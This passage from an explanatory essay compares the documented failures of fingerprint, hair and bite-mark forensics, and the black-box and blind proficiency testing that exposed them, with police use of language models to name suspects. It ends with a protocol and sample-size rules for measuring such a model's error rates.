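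The other case, in Brazil, is disputed. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it can be hard to tell whether a message was a plan, a reaction to something the model had written or part of a story.

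If the police arrest someone before an attack, even complete records cannot show whether the attack would have happened. The Florida man's guilty plea establishes that he committed an offence, but not that he would have killed anyone. To calculate the precision of these referrals, an evaluator would first have to decide what makes one correct, such as a conviction, the discovery of a weapon or an independent finding that the threat was serious.

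Companies file far more reports about child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. The page does not show how many were useful to investigators or how many began with a language model's judgement, so the total can't be compared directly with the 200 referrals about violence.

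Officials in New Mexico called many of the tips they received from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal law that requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. The testimony does not include the share of tips that were useless, and a tip may be useless because it contains too little information to act on rather than because it accuses an innocent person.

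The law may still help explain the volume of reports. A company that fears punishment for missing a case has a reason to lower its threshold for reporting, which finds more offenders but also flags more innocent people. The police then have to check the extra reports, and if they do it badly, the people wrongly reported suffer the consequences.

OpenAI has promised to publish a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the error rates of its age-prediction system. To calculate how many of its referrals were correct, OpenAI would also need the police to tell it what they found in each case.

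## What went wrong in fingerprint, bite-mark and hair analysis

Before language models, forensic examiners attributed marks and hairs from crime scenes to suspects by comparing them with samples the suspects provided. Courts relied on fingerprint, hair and bite-mark comparisons for decades without sound measurements of how often they were wrong. All three methods have led to false accusations, but for different reasons.

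### The Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and shared them through Interpol. The FBI ran one of the prints through a database of millions, and the software returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared these with the Madrid print by eye and concluded that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

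All three were wrong. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the database. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes the risk in this kind of search. The software returns the prints most similar to the one from the crime scene even if the true source is missing, and among millions of prints one can be confusingly similar. Ten points in the Madrid print where a ridge ends or splits were in much the same positions on both men's fingers.

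After finding ten similar points, the examiners used Mayfield's print to interpret the blurred parts of the Madrid print, and thought they saw points there that Daoud's finger does not have. They ended up with at least 15 points, more than the 12 that many supporters of a fixed minimum ask for. They also relied on pores and other tiny details, none of which matched Daoud's prints.

Under FBI rules, a single difference that the examiner could not explain ruled out a match. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's. The examiners attributed this to a different finger, perhaps another person's, touching the same spot. But the ridges lined up across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides, which suggested a single touch.

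On 13 April the FBI learned that Spanish police had compared the prints and found no match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". The laboratory did not ask a new examiner to compare the prints. On 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone whose testimony matters to a case and who might otherwise be unavailable. At a meeting with the FBI, the Spanish police had agreed only to look at the prints again, but the FBI's affidavit described the meeting so ambiguously that the judge apparently believed they now agreed with the FBI.

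On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it was Daoud's. Mayfield went home on 20 May after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

The second FBI examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened thought this had biased his check. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any pressure to support a colleague. But the court had appointed that expert to review the FBI's conclusion, so he also knew that the FBI had declared a match. His agreement does not show what an examiner who had not been told would have decided.

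The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they made the match. By the time the Spanish objected, they knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a character in washing-machine advertisements. A prosecutor called Mayfield's religion a "mildly corroborating factor". Round-the-clock surveillance and secret searches found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

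For a century, courts heard that fingerprint examiners were always right. The FBI's standard for a match was 100% certainty. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), notes that the US Department of Justice described fingerprinting as "infallible" in 1984. Examiners usually get the right answer, but by 2016 one study suggested that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306, and another suggested it could be as high as 1 in 18.

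### Hair under the microscope

Hair examiners compare two hairs under a microscope and judge whether they could have come from the same person. A 1974 study suggested that hairs from two different people would look alike only about once in 40,000 comparisons. But the study's examiner knew that every pair came from different people, and may have looked for differences as a result.

PCAST describes a similar study from 1990 with two examiners. They too found no matches between different people's hairs, but of the 15 pairs that should have matched, both examiners matched only two. A method that never declares a match has a false positive rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of sensitivity.

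In a 1978 test, three trainees each received one hair and searched for its match among hairs from 100 people. All three picked the right person, but one also picked three wrong people. With three errors in about 300 comparisons, the false positive rate was only 1%, yet half of the six matches were wrong. Three people guessing would almost never all find the right person, so the comparison carried some information, but far too little to prove whose hair it was.

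The Justice Department later reported the careless trainee's three errors as one. According to the original paper, the trainee withdrew one of his wrong choices after talking to colleagues. The paper's author ruled out one of the two remaining wrong choices but could not distinguish the other from the true match. A second experienced examiner ruled out only the one that the author could not.

In 2002, FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to check hairs that their own laboratory had examined in real cases. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 cases, but in 9 of those (11%) the DNA showed that they came from different people. The real share may be higher, because mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child and many people can share the same type, so hairs with matching DNA can still come from different people.

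This 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate. Very different false positive rates could produce the same 11%. Suppose a laboratory compares 1,000 hairs with suspects' hair and always declares a match when the hair is the suspect's.

| Hairs that really came from the suspect | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
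| 800 | 100 of 200 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 25 of 800 | 11% | 3% |

PCAST considers the share of matches that were wrong far more important than the false positive rate, because the share describes what happened in real casework. It does describe the FBI's cases, but it depends on the base rate, so it could differ at another laboratory.

The FBI's examiners also exaggerated what their results meant. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing old testimony with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), the review covers nearly 3,000 cases. In some, examiners stated or implied that a hair could only have come from the defendant. In others they gave a probability, although nobody knows how many people have hair that looks the same.

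By spring 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 of the hair analysis cases. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony helped to incriminate the defendant, and that testimony contained errors in 257 (96%), according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences. The FBI found errors in 33 of those cases, and nine of the defendants had already been executed. The Innocence Project's joint statement *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) adds that 26 of 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports.

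The 96% figure measures how examiners described their results, not how often they accused the wrong person. An examiner could link a hair to the right man and still claim far more certainty than a microscopic comparison could support. The review does not show how many of the 257 defendants were innocent. It does show that nearly every examiner in the unit testified this way, so the problem was not limited to a few careless individuals. The examiners also trained between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts in the same techniques, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015).

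### Bite marks

Bite-mark examiners compare an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth, but first they have to decide whether the injury is a bite. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists in the US, ran a study in which examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and judged whether there was enough evidence to say if each one was a human bite. The 38 examiners who completed the study all agreed in only four cases. At least 90% of them agreed in 20 cases.

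In an Australian study that PCAST also describes, 15 forensic dentists looked at six injuries, five of which living victims had confirmed were bites. The dentists' opinions varied widely on all six, and those with the most experience tended to disagree the most. One was certain that an injury came from teeth because of a similar case earlier that year. Another, who had "never seen anything like that", doubted that the same injury was a bite.

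Other studies tested whether examiners could tell whose teeth had made a bite:

| Year | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Two examiners matched bites in fresh pig skin to 24 volunteers | 28% wrong for photographs taken at once, 65% after an hour, 84% after a day |
| 2001 | 32 certified examiners compared four bites with seven sets of teeth | 11% of comparisons with the wrong teeth declared at least a possible match |
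| 2001 | 10 certified examiners each did ten tests with two possible biters | Average false positive rate of 15.9% |
| 2010 | Examiners saw bites by someone whose teeth were not among the three sets provided | Certified examiners named a wrong person 17% of the time |

The first three tests probably understate the rate of false matches in real cases, because the true biter was always or nearly always among the choices.

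Examiners had defended bite-mark analysis by arguing that everyone's teeth are different. A widely cited 1984 paper took 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax and put the chance that two would agree on all 12 at less than one in six trillion. It multiplied the probabilities as if the measurements were independent, without any evidence that they were. In 2010 other researchers scanned 344 sets of teeth and found 32 matches on five teeth, although the same kind of calculation put the chance of finding even one at less than one in a million.

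*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 400 sources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. It concluded that the data do not support any of the method's three premises: that people's front teeth are unique, that skin records them accurately, and that examiners can analyse the marks accurately. Skin stretches, the victim moves, and the injury swells and heals. Bites by one person on the same victim can look different. NIST published the final version in March 2023 with minor updates.

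Courts convicted people on this evidence. Robert Lee Stinson was wrongly convicted of murder in Wisconsin after forensic dentists linked him to bite marks. In *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, three organisations of forensic dentists point out that there was other evidence against him, and that forensic dentists working without pay later helped to overturn the conviction.

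### Two kinds of validity

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the forensic sciences in 2009 at the request of Congress. It found that problems were systemic rather than the work of a few bad analysts or laboratories. Many pattern-comparison methods had no well-defined system for determining error rates, and prosecutors were using much of this evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation". By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 convicted people, and many of their cases had involved faulty forensic testimony.

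President Obama then asked his advisers what else science could do. PCAST responded by separating two questions that courts had often run together. The first is whether a method can work at all. PCAST calls this foundational validity, and it requires studies showing that the method is:

- repeatable, meaning that the same examiner reaches the same result again;
- reproducible, meaning that different examiners reach the same result;
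- accurate, with a measured error rate low enough for the intended use.

The second question, which PCAST calls validity as applied, is whether the examiner applied the method properly in the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, must have used it reliably in this case, and must not claim more than the studies support. If a method wrongly declares a match once in 50 comparisons, an expert who implies a lower rate fails the last requirement even if the match is correct. The two questions correspond to two requirements of Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, that methods be reliable and that they be reliably applied.

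PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, though with a substantial false positive rate that many jurors would not expect. Mayfield's case was therefore a failure of validity as applied, because the examiners used the method badly and then expressed complete certainty. PCAST found no studies establishing the foundational validity of microscopic hair comparison. It judged bite-mark analysis so far from valid that it advised against spending significant money on trying to improve it.

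These verdicts suggest three ways a method can go wrong. Fingerprint comparison was useful, but nobody told the court how often it failed. Hair comparison gave some information, but examiners presented it as proof. For bite marks, there was no good evidence that examiners could do the task at all. The distinction between hair and bite marks is not sharp, because neither method passed PCAST's test and the evidence that hair comparison works comes from small studies.

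Each failure needs a different remedy. Measuring and disclosing the error rate would do much to fix the first. The second also requires experts to claim less. More careful wording cannot fix the third, because the method itself does not work.

### What prosecutors and practitioners objected

On the day PCAST published its report, the Justice Department said the report had left out "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. PCAST asked for the studies and received responses from 26 parties. It considered more than 400 papers they cited, most of which it had already reviewed (PCAST, 2017). In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

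Many forensic organisations argued that a method could also be validated in other ways, such as through examiners' training and experience. Fingerprint experts compared themselves to doctors, who often rely on judgement when firm evidence is lacking. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires doctors' methods to be reliable. It also noted that nobody had proposed another way to find out how often examiners are right. Mayfield's case supports PCAST, because experienced examiners misidentified him.

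Hair specialists acknowledged that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made the discipline "any less scientific". The Justice Department had argued that when an examiner links a hair to the wrong person, this may be a limitation of the science and not an error. PCAST called that disingenuous. A prosecutor who tells a jury that two hairs look the same wants the jury to give that similarity weight, but the jury cannot know how much it deserves without an error rate.

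Fingerprint specialists feared that if only studies that count examiners' errors could establish validity, laboratories would spend their limited money on those studies and neglect research into better, more objective methods. PCAST largely agreed where a method's accuracy was already known, as with fingerprints. For other methods, it said examiners could keep testifying only if they had evidence that their current method worked. The alternative was to stop testifying and develop an objective replacement.

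The forensic dentists objected to NIST's review. They said the misidentifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and that their profession had long since stopped attributing bites to individuals. They complained that no forensic dentist was among the review's authors and that one of its main sources was an unpublished study. They also argued that a bite mark can still rule out an innocent suspect.

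The last argument depends on the same premises. If skin can distort a bite so much that the biter's teeth no longer seem to fit, an examiner can wrongly rule out the guilty person. Sauerwein and colleagues also found no support for using bite marks to exclude people. The dentists' complaint about the unpublished study is fair, but other studies had similar findings. The national committee that writes standards for forensic dentistry no longer develops any for recognising or comparing bite marks, according to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023).

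Some practitioners also worried that courts would fail to convict guilty people if they excluded bite-mark evidence. PCAST replied that an unreliable method does not become reliable because a case is weak. It cited DNA analysis, which was also unreliable when courts first used it. After a New York court ruled DNA evidence inadmissible in a 1989 case, scientists collaborated on better procedures, and the method became the most trusted in forensic science.

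### Which failure each use of language models resembles

PCAST wrote that its approach could be applied to any method that compares features, including future ones based on internet browsing patterns, though it did not discuss language models. Under this approach, scientists can test each step of an objective method separately, because the steps are precisely defined. The steps of a subjective method are in the examiner's head, so scientists have to test the method as a whole by giving examiners many cases with known answers.

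A language model runs automatically, but nobody can write down the steps by which its billions of parameters produce a suspect's name. Testing one is therefore more like testing a human examiner than testing a laboratory instrument.

Of the ways investigators use language models, linking anonymous accounts to people is the most like fingerprint comparison. Lermen and colleagues showed that it can work well, but as with fingerprints, a search can return a close match to the wrong person when the true source is not among the candidates. The main risk is that an investigator will give no error rate, or will quote the precision measured in a test when nobody knows whether the real search includes the account's author.

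Naming the group behind a cyberattack is more like hair comparison. Rani and Shukla's system did far better than chance, so its answers are informative, but its wrong answers also came with persuasive reasons. If an analyst reports "the attack was carried out by APT28" when the evidence supports only "the techniques resemble APT28's", the analyst has overstated the result, as the FBI's hair examiners did.

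Asking a language model whether a person or group is dangerous is the closest parallel to bite-mark analysis. It is often unclear what would make the answer correct, and there is little evidence that models can make this judgement. They may prove more accurate than bite-mark analysis, but companies such as OpenAI have not published the figures needed to check.

Detecting insider threats falls somewhere in between. Ten models gave conflicting answers about whether Chris, the employee whose account was hijacked, was innocent, much as dentists disagreed about injuries. Unlike many of those injuries, his case had a known answer, which two models gave. A test with more companies and more victims could show whether the method is usable.

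The parallels apply to individual tasks rather than to products. In one conversation, an investigator can ask a model to copy a phone number from a file, compare two writing styles and judge whether the writer is violent. The model will give all three answers in the same confident prose, although the evidence behind them differs as much as the evidence behind fingerprint and bite-mark analysis.

### Where the comparison breaks down

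A model is in some ways easier to validate than an examiner. A laboratory can run a model on thousands of solved cases in a day, while human examiners manage a few dozen before they tire or have to return to work. The laboratory can also withhold information that might bias the model. After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. Software can enforce this order by having a model describe the evidence in one session and compare it with the suspects in another.

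A model's work can also be easier to reconstruct than an examiner's. The examiner who verified the Mayfield match declined to be interviewed, and FBI rules had not required him to write down how he reached his conclusion. Others can rerun a model on the same case if the agency has kept the prompt and the exact version of the model.

A language model's test results apply only to the version tested. An examiner's skills change slowly, but a company can replace a model overnight, and the new version may make different mistakes. A change in method can greatly alter a result even when the evidence stays the same. In 2015, Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate old statistics for samples containing several people's DNA. In one case, the chance of a coincidental match rose from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. PCAST reports that the laboratories had changed their calculation method. The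 state's laboratory system alone listed more than 24,000 cases with such mixtures.

Software written to interpret DNA mixtures is probably a closer precedent for language models than any human examiner. By 2014 there were at least eight such programs. In a New York murder case, two of them reached different conclusions about whether the defendant's DNA could be in a sample from the victim's fingernail, and the judge excluded the evidence. PCAST found the two leading programs reliable for mixtures of three people if each person contributed at least a fifth of the DNA. It found too little evidence of reliability beyond that range, and noted that the developers had done most of the studies.

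By the same standard, a model tested on English-language reports about well-known hacking groups has not been validated for a Korean-language report about a new one. The range of validated conditions is also harder to define for a language model than for DNA software. A DNA mixture has a countable number of contributors, but an investigator can phrase a question in endless ways, and each wording may change the error rate.

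Errors are also distributed differently among human examiners than among police forces using a language model. In a study of 218 firearms examiners described by PCAST, five made 20 of the 22 false matches. A laboratory could have avoided most of the errors by finding and retraining those five. If 200 police forces use the same model, they all share its weaknesses. The FBI's hair examiners spread their mistakes to hundreds of analysts through years of training courses, and a software update could spread a model's mistakes as widely in an afternoon.

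A shared error is at least easier to correct once someone notices it. The hair review had covered only about a sixth of its cases after three years, partly because reviewers had to find and read old trial transcripts. If police forces kept complete records, they could search for every case in which a faulty version of a language model named a suspect, and rerun them.

PCAST set its criteria only for evidence that prosecutors present in court, and it accepted that detectives may use exploratory methods to find leads. Defenders of investigative AI could also argue that the criteria therefore don't apply to investigations, but a false match can harm someone who is never tried. Mayfield never stood trial, yet the false match led to secret searches of his home and office and then to two weeks in jail. During the first week, he spent up to 22 hours a day in his cell.

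## How to measure an error rate: black-box studies and blind proficiency tests

After the FBI wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid fingerprint, a committee at its laboratory recommended research into how often fingerprint examiners are right. This led to a black-box study. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* explains that such a study measures the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them. Researchers give examiners cases with known answers and count the mistakes, and they can test language models the same way.

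### Testing fingerprint examiners

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested 169 fingerprint examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They collected prints under controlled conditions, so they knew whose finger had left each one. They made 744 pairs, each with a print like those found at crime scenes and a reference print like those police take from suspects. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 224, they searched an FBI database of 580 million fingers for prints that looked similar but belonged to someone else.

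Each examiner received about 100 pairs and had several weeks to complete them. The software first showed the crime-scene print alone, and the examiner decided whether it was clear enough to use. If it was, the reference print appeared and the examiner chose between identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) and inconclusive. Examiners could not go back to an earlier pair.

The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.15%, which the paper rounds to 0.1%. They wrongly excluded the right finger in 7.5% of comparisons. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one such exclusion, but 65% said they were unaware of ever having made one since their training, so years of casework had evidently not shown them how often they were wrong.

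No two examiners made the same false positive error, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's conclusion would probably have caught all six.

The FBI's database has since grown to 1.28 billion fingers, according to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), the draft instructions for a follow-up study. A larger database is more likely to contain a close look-alike. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, by Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), 156 examiners compared prints found by searching the FBI's database. Each examiner compared 100 pairs without knowing that only 20 matched.

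The examiners declared a false match in 0.2% of their responses to non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching ones. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database raised the rate of false matches. These percentages include prints that examiners judged unusable, so they are not directly comparable with the 2011 figures.

*Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, so the published error rate of 0.2% represents roughly 20 errors. One examiner made more than half of them. Without that examiner, the published rate would have been less than half as high.

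### Volunteers and missing answers

Khan and Carriquiry (2023) raise two objections to this line of research in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, one of which concerns who signs up. As far as they know, every black-box study so far has let examiners choose whether to take part. Most of Ulery and colleagues' examiners were volunteers, and the organisers of the newer study recruited through an open call (*Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022*, 2023). Volunteers may be better at the task than examiners who avoid the test.

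Some studies also exclude examiners who might do worse. A study of bullet comparisons by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory admitted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the US. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had testified in court and found that only 38% were both current members of the association and publicly employed, so most would have been ineligible for the study. The 60 were not a random sample. The FBI used the FBI/Ames study to tell a court that qualified examiners have a very low false positive rate.

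The other objection is that many answers are missing. By Khan and Carriquiry's count, a third of the people who enrolled in the 2011 fingerprint study supplied no answers. The problem was worse in a study of palm prints, *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons*, which reported a false positive rate of 0.7%. Of the 328 people who enrolled, only 185 gave a decision on at least one non-matching pair, and they gave 2,560 of the 4,070 decisions asked of them. If everyone who enrolled had finished, there would have been 7,216 decisions.

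Missing answers can distort a measured error rate if examiners who make more errors also skip more pairs. The palm-print study gives weak evidence of this. Examiners who worked outside the US were 18% of the participants but made half of the false positives, and they were more likely to leave most of their pairs blank. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories also made more errors and were more likely to leave most of their pairs blank. The evidence is weak because two other traits linked to errors showed no such pattern.

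Khan and Carriquiry showed how much this could matter by simulating a study like the one on bullets, in which ten error-prone examiners made most of the mistakes. They assumed that examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The reported false positive rate in the simulation was 0.7%, the same as in the real study, but the rate over all the comparisons, including the skipped ones, was 3.6%.

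The simulation shows that a low published error rate can hide a much higher one, but not that this happened. Partial data later released from the FBI study show that all the false positives came from examiners who had answered everything, unlike in the simulation. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge this and recommend inviting a random sample from professional membership lists and publishing every assigned comparison, including the unanswered ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan, 2023) uses statistical models to account for missing responses.

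Both problems can take other forms in tests of language models. A vendor might test its tool only with its most careful customers. Answers can be missing because the model refuses, the software times out or the scoring program cannot read the output. If long, messy files cause both crashes and wrong names, an evaluator who drops the crashed cases will underestimate the error rate.

### Three ways to count "inconclusive"

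An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has neither accused anyone nor found the source. Most black-box studies count such answers as correct when calculating error rates. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculates the 2011 fingerprint results in other ways. The table shows those figures beside the same calculation for Lermen and colleagues' web-searching agent, which named 226 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained 86 times.

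| How the evaluator treats "inconclusive" or an abstention | Fingerprints: false positives | Fingerprints: false negatives | Agent: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as correct | 0.1% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Leaves it out | 0.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Counts it as wrong | 21% | 55% | 32.9% |

The number of false accusations is the same in every row. Counting abstentions as wrong overstates how often a tool accuses innocent people, but counting them as correct can make a tool that rarely answers look more reliable than it is. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 cases. The first names someone in five cases and gets one wrong, while the second names someone in all 100 and gets two wrong. With abstentions counted as correct, the first model has an error rate of 1% and the second 2%. But 20% of the people the first model names are innocent, compared with 2% for the second.

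Leaving abstentions out can be just as misleading. In the bullet study, one group of examiners never ruled out a gun based on fine markings alone. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid doing so unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model. So when two bullets came from different guns, these examiners could answer only "same gun" or "inconclusive". Their false positive rate was 0.4% with inconclusive answers counted as correct and 100% with them left out, because only the errors remained.

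Likewise, when the culprit is not on a language model's list of suspects, the evaluator should count an abstention as correct. When the culprit is on the list, an abstention misses the culprit without accusing anyone, and the evaluator should report it separately. Publishing the number of right names, wrong names and abstentions for each kind of case lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

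Patterns of abstention can also show whether a tool abstains too readily or the cases are too hard. Luby and Kadane imagine two studies in which a quarter of the answers are inconclusive. In one, two of the eight examiners never reach a conclusion, so the inconclusive answers reflect those two people. In the other, all eight find the same one of four items inconclusive, which suggests that the item contains too little information. Real results fall in between. An evaluator could make the same comparison by giving several models and analysts the same files. If only one model abstains on a file that the others solve, the file probably contains enough information.

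### Blind tests in Houston

Examiners in a black-box study know they are taking a test and may work more carefully than usual. In a US study from 1977, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) cite this study in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* and describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mostly for the city's police, has disguised its own tests since 2015.

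A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, makes up the cases. It generates fake names on a website, picks a real Houston street from an online map and gets a real case number from the police records system. For a drink-driving case, staff remove the supplier's label from a blood sample with a known alcohol content and put it in an ordinary police kit. For a burglary, a volunteer might wipe a crowbar clean, then handle it as a burglar would. The volunteers' reference prints are in the local fingerprint database under invented names. Several officers have agreed to let the division send requests in their names, and it tells them each time in case an analyst calls with a question.

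The planted cases must not set off a real investigation. Staff use only property and nonviolent crimes for the fingerprint tests, because the laboratory searches prints from those crimes in the local database but not the state or federal ones. A separate check keeps the test DNA out of the national DNA database.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division planted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily according to the division, and recognised 51 as tests. They spotted 11% of the drug cases but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons. Some analysts noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, or found prints where nobody would normally hold a crowbar. One firearms examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Analysts win a gift card for correctly reporting a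 test and pay a dollar for reporting a real case as one.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution, because the laboratory sets and marks its own tests. "Satisfactory" does not always mean the analyst found the expected answer. If a handled object yields no usable prints, for example, the analyst passes for applying the right techniques in the right order. When one analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, the division found that it had itself contaminated the sample.

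The tests also exposed problems outside the analysis. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box for fingerprint work on a drug package, and the laboratory added another check. A declared test of the drug analysis alone would not have included that box.

Inconclusive answers matter here too. *Blind testing in firearms* reports the results of 51 planted cases, many of them deliberately difficult. The examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they answered "inconclusive" in 106 of 143 comparisons of items from different guns.

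The programme has continued. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes two years of tests in which the division planted 376 fingerprints in 144 cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) lists planted cases in nine categories of work during 2025.

### A protocol for language models

Suppose a police force wants to use a language model to find the author of anonymous threats. An officer gives the model the messages and information about several possible authors, and the model either names one or answers "unknown". A sound test would use cases whose correct answers are known to the testers, as in a black-box study, and make them as realistic as Houston's.

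The force needs cases that resemble its own work but whose answers are certain. Old solved cases are realistic, but a conviction can be wrong, and solved cases are probably easier than unsolved ones. Volunteers could instead write threats on assignment, which makes the author certain but may make the messages less natural. Using both kinds of case and reporting the results separately would show whether the error rate differs between them.

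The innocent candidates should be people whom an investigator might confuse with the author. If the author is a nurse in Leeds who posts about motorbikes, the list should include other nurses in Leeds who ride motorbikes, because randomly chosen people would make the test too easy. Ulery and colleagues took the same approach when they searched a huge database for similar prints.

In many of the cases, the list of candidates should omit the true author, and neither the officer nor the model should be told how many such cases there are. These cases measure false accusations best, because the tool cannot score well by just picking the most likely candidate.

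The answers must also be absent from the model's training data. A model trained on news reports about a famous case may name the culprit without analysing the evidence. The force should use unpublished cases, or cases that became public only after the model's training ended. If the tool can search the web, the evaluator must also stop it from finding reports of the verdict. The supplier could train the model on any test cases it has seen, so the force needs a contract that forbids this and a set of cases that it never reuses.

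The test has to cover the whole procedure, including the prompts, the search software, the officer who uses them and the rule for acting on an answer. If officers normally write their own prompts, the test should not use one that an engineer spent a month refining. *Measuring Accuracy of Automated Parsing and Categorization Tools and Processes* (James, Lopez-Fernandez and Gladyhsev, 2015) proposes this approach for examining computers. It compares the evidence an investigator finds with the tool to the results of a thorough, peer-reviewed examination.

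In their example, the process reports seven items, of which five are relevant, and misses another five. Its precision is 71% and its sensitivity 50%, so finding the evidence is a larger problem than judging it. Tracking the two figures over time can show when software or training has fallen out of date. The method's weakness is that the experts who set the standard can also miss relevant items. If the tool finds one of these, it is wrongly counted as a false positive. James and colleagues therefore have a person check the apparent false positives, and a force would need to do the same.

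An overall error rate can hide a group of cases in which the tool does badly. In the 2011 fingerprint study, four of the five crime-scene prints that led to false matches came from galvanised metal, compared with 18% of the crime-scene prints in non-matching pairs. For anonymous messages, the force should report results separately by language, text length and whether the candidates are native speakers, with enough cases in each group to be informative.

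Some officers should work on cases from the same pool without the model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a false positive rate of 2% is better or worse than current practice. The force should assign cases to the two groups at random, so that the group using the model does not get the easier ones.

Finally, the force has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the force changes its prompts. Human examiners are inconsistent too. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners some of the same fingerprint pairs again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive. Two versions of a model with the same error rate can accuse different innocent people, so after a software update an evaluator should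 compare the versions case by case and check whether changed answers have become abstentions or now name different people.

### How many cases are enough

A tool can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. Suppose it wrongly accuses someone in a share p of the cases where it should abstain. The chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases of this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

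After n cases without an error, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it is applied to results from this section and the earlier one on large searches:

| Test without errors | Number of cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, items from different guns, inconclusive answers left out | 37 | 8% |
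| Houston, items from different guns, inconclusive answers counted as correct | 143 | 2% |
| Lermen and colleagues, people without a match | 5,000 | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700 |
| A test to support screening 10,000 employees | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

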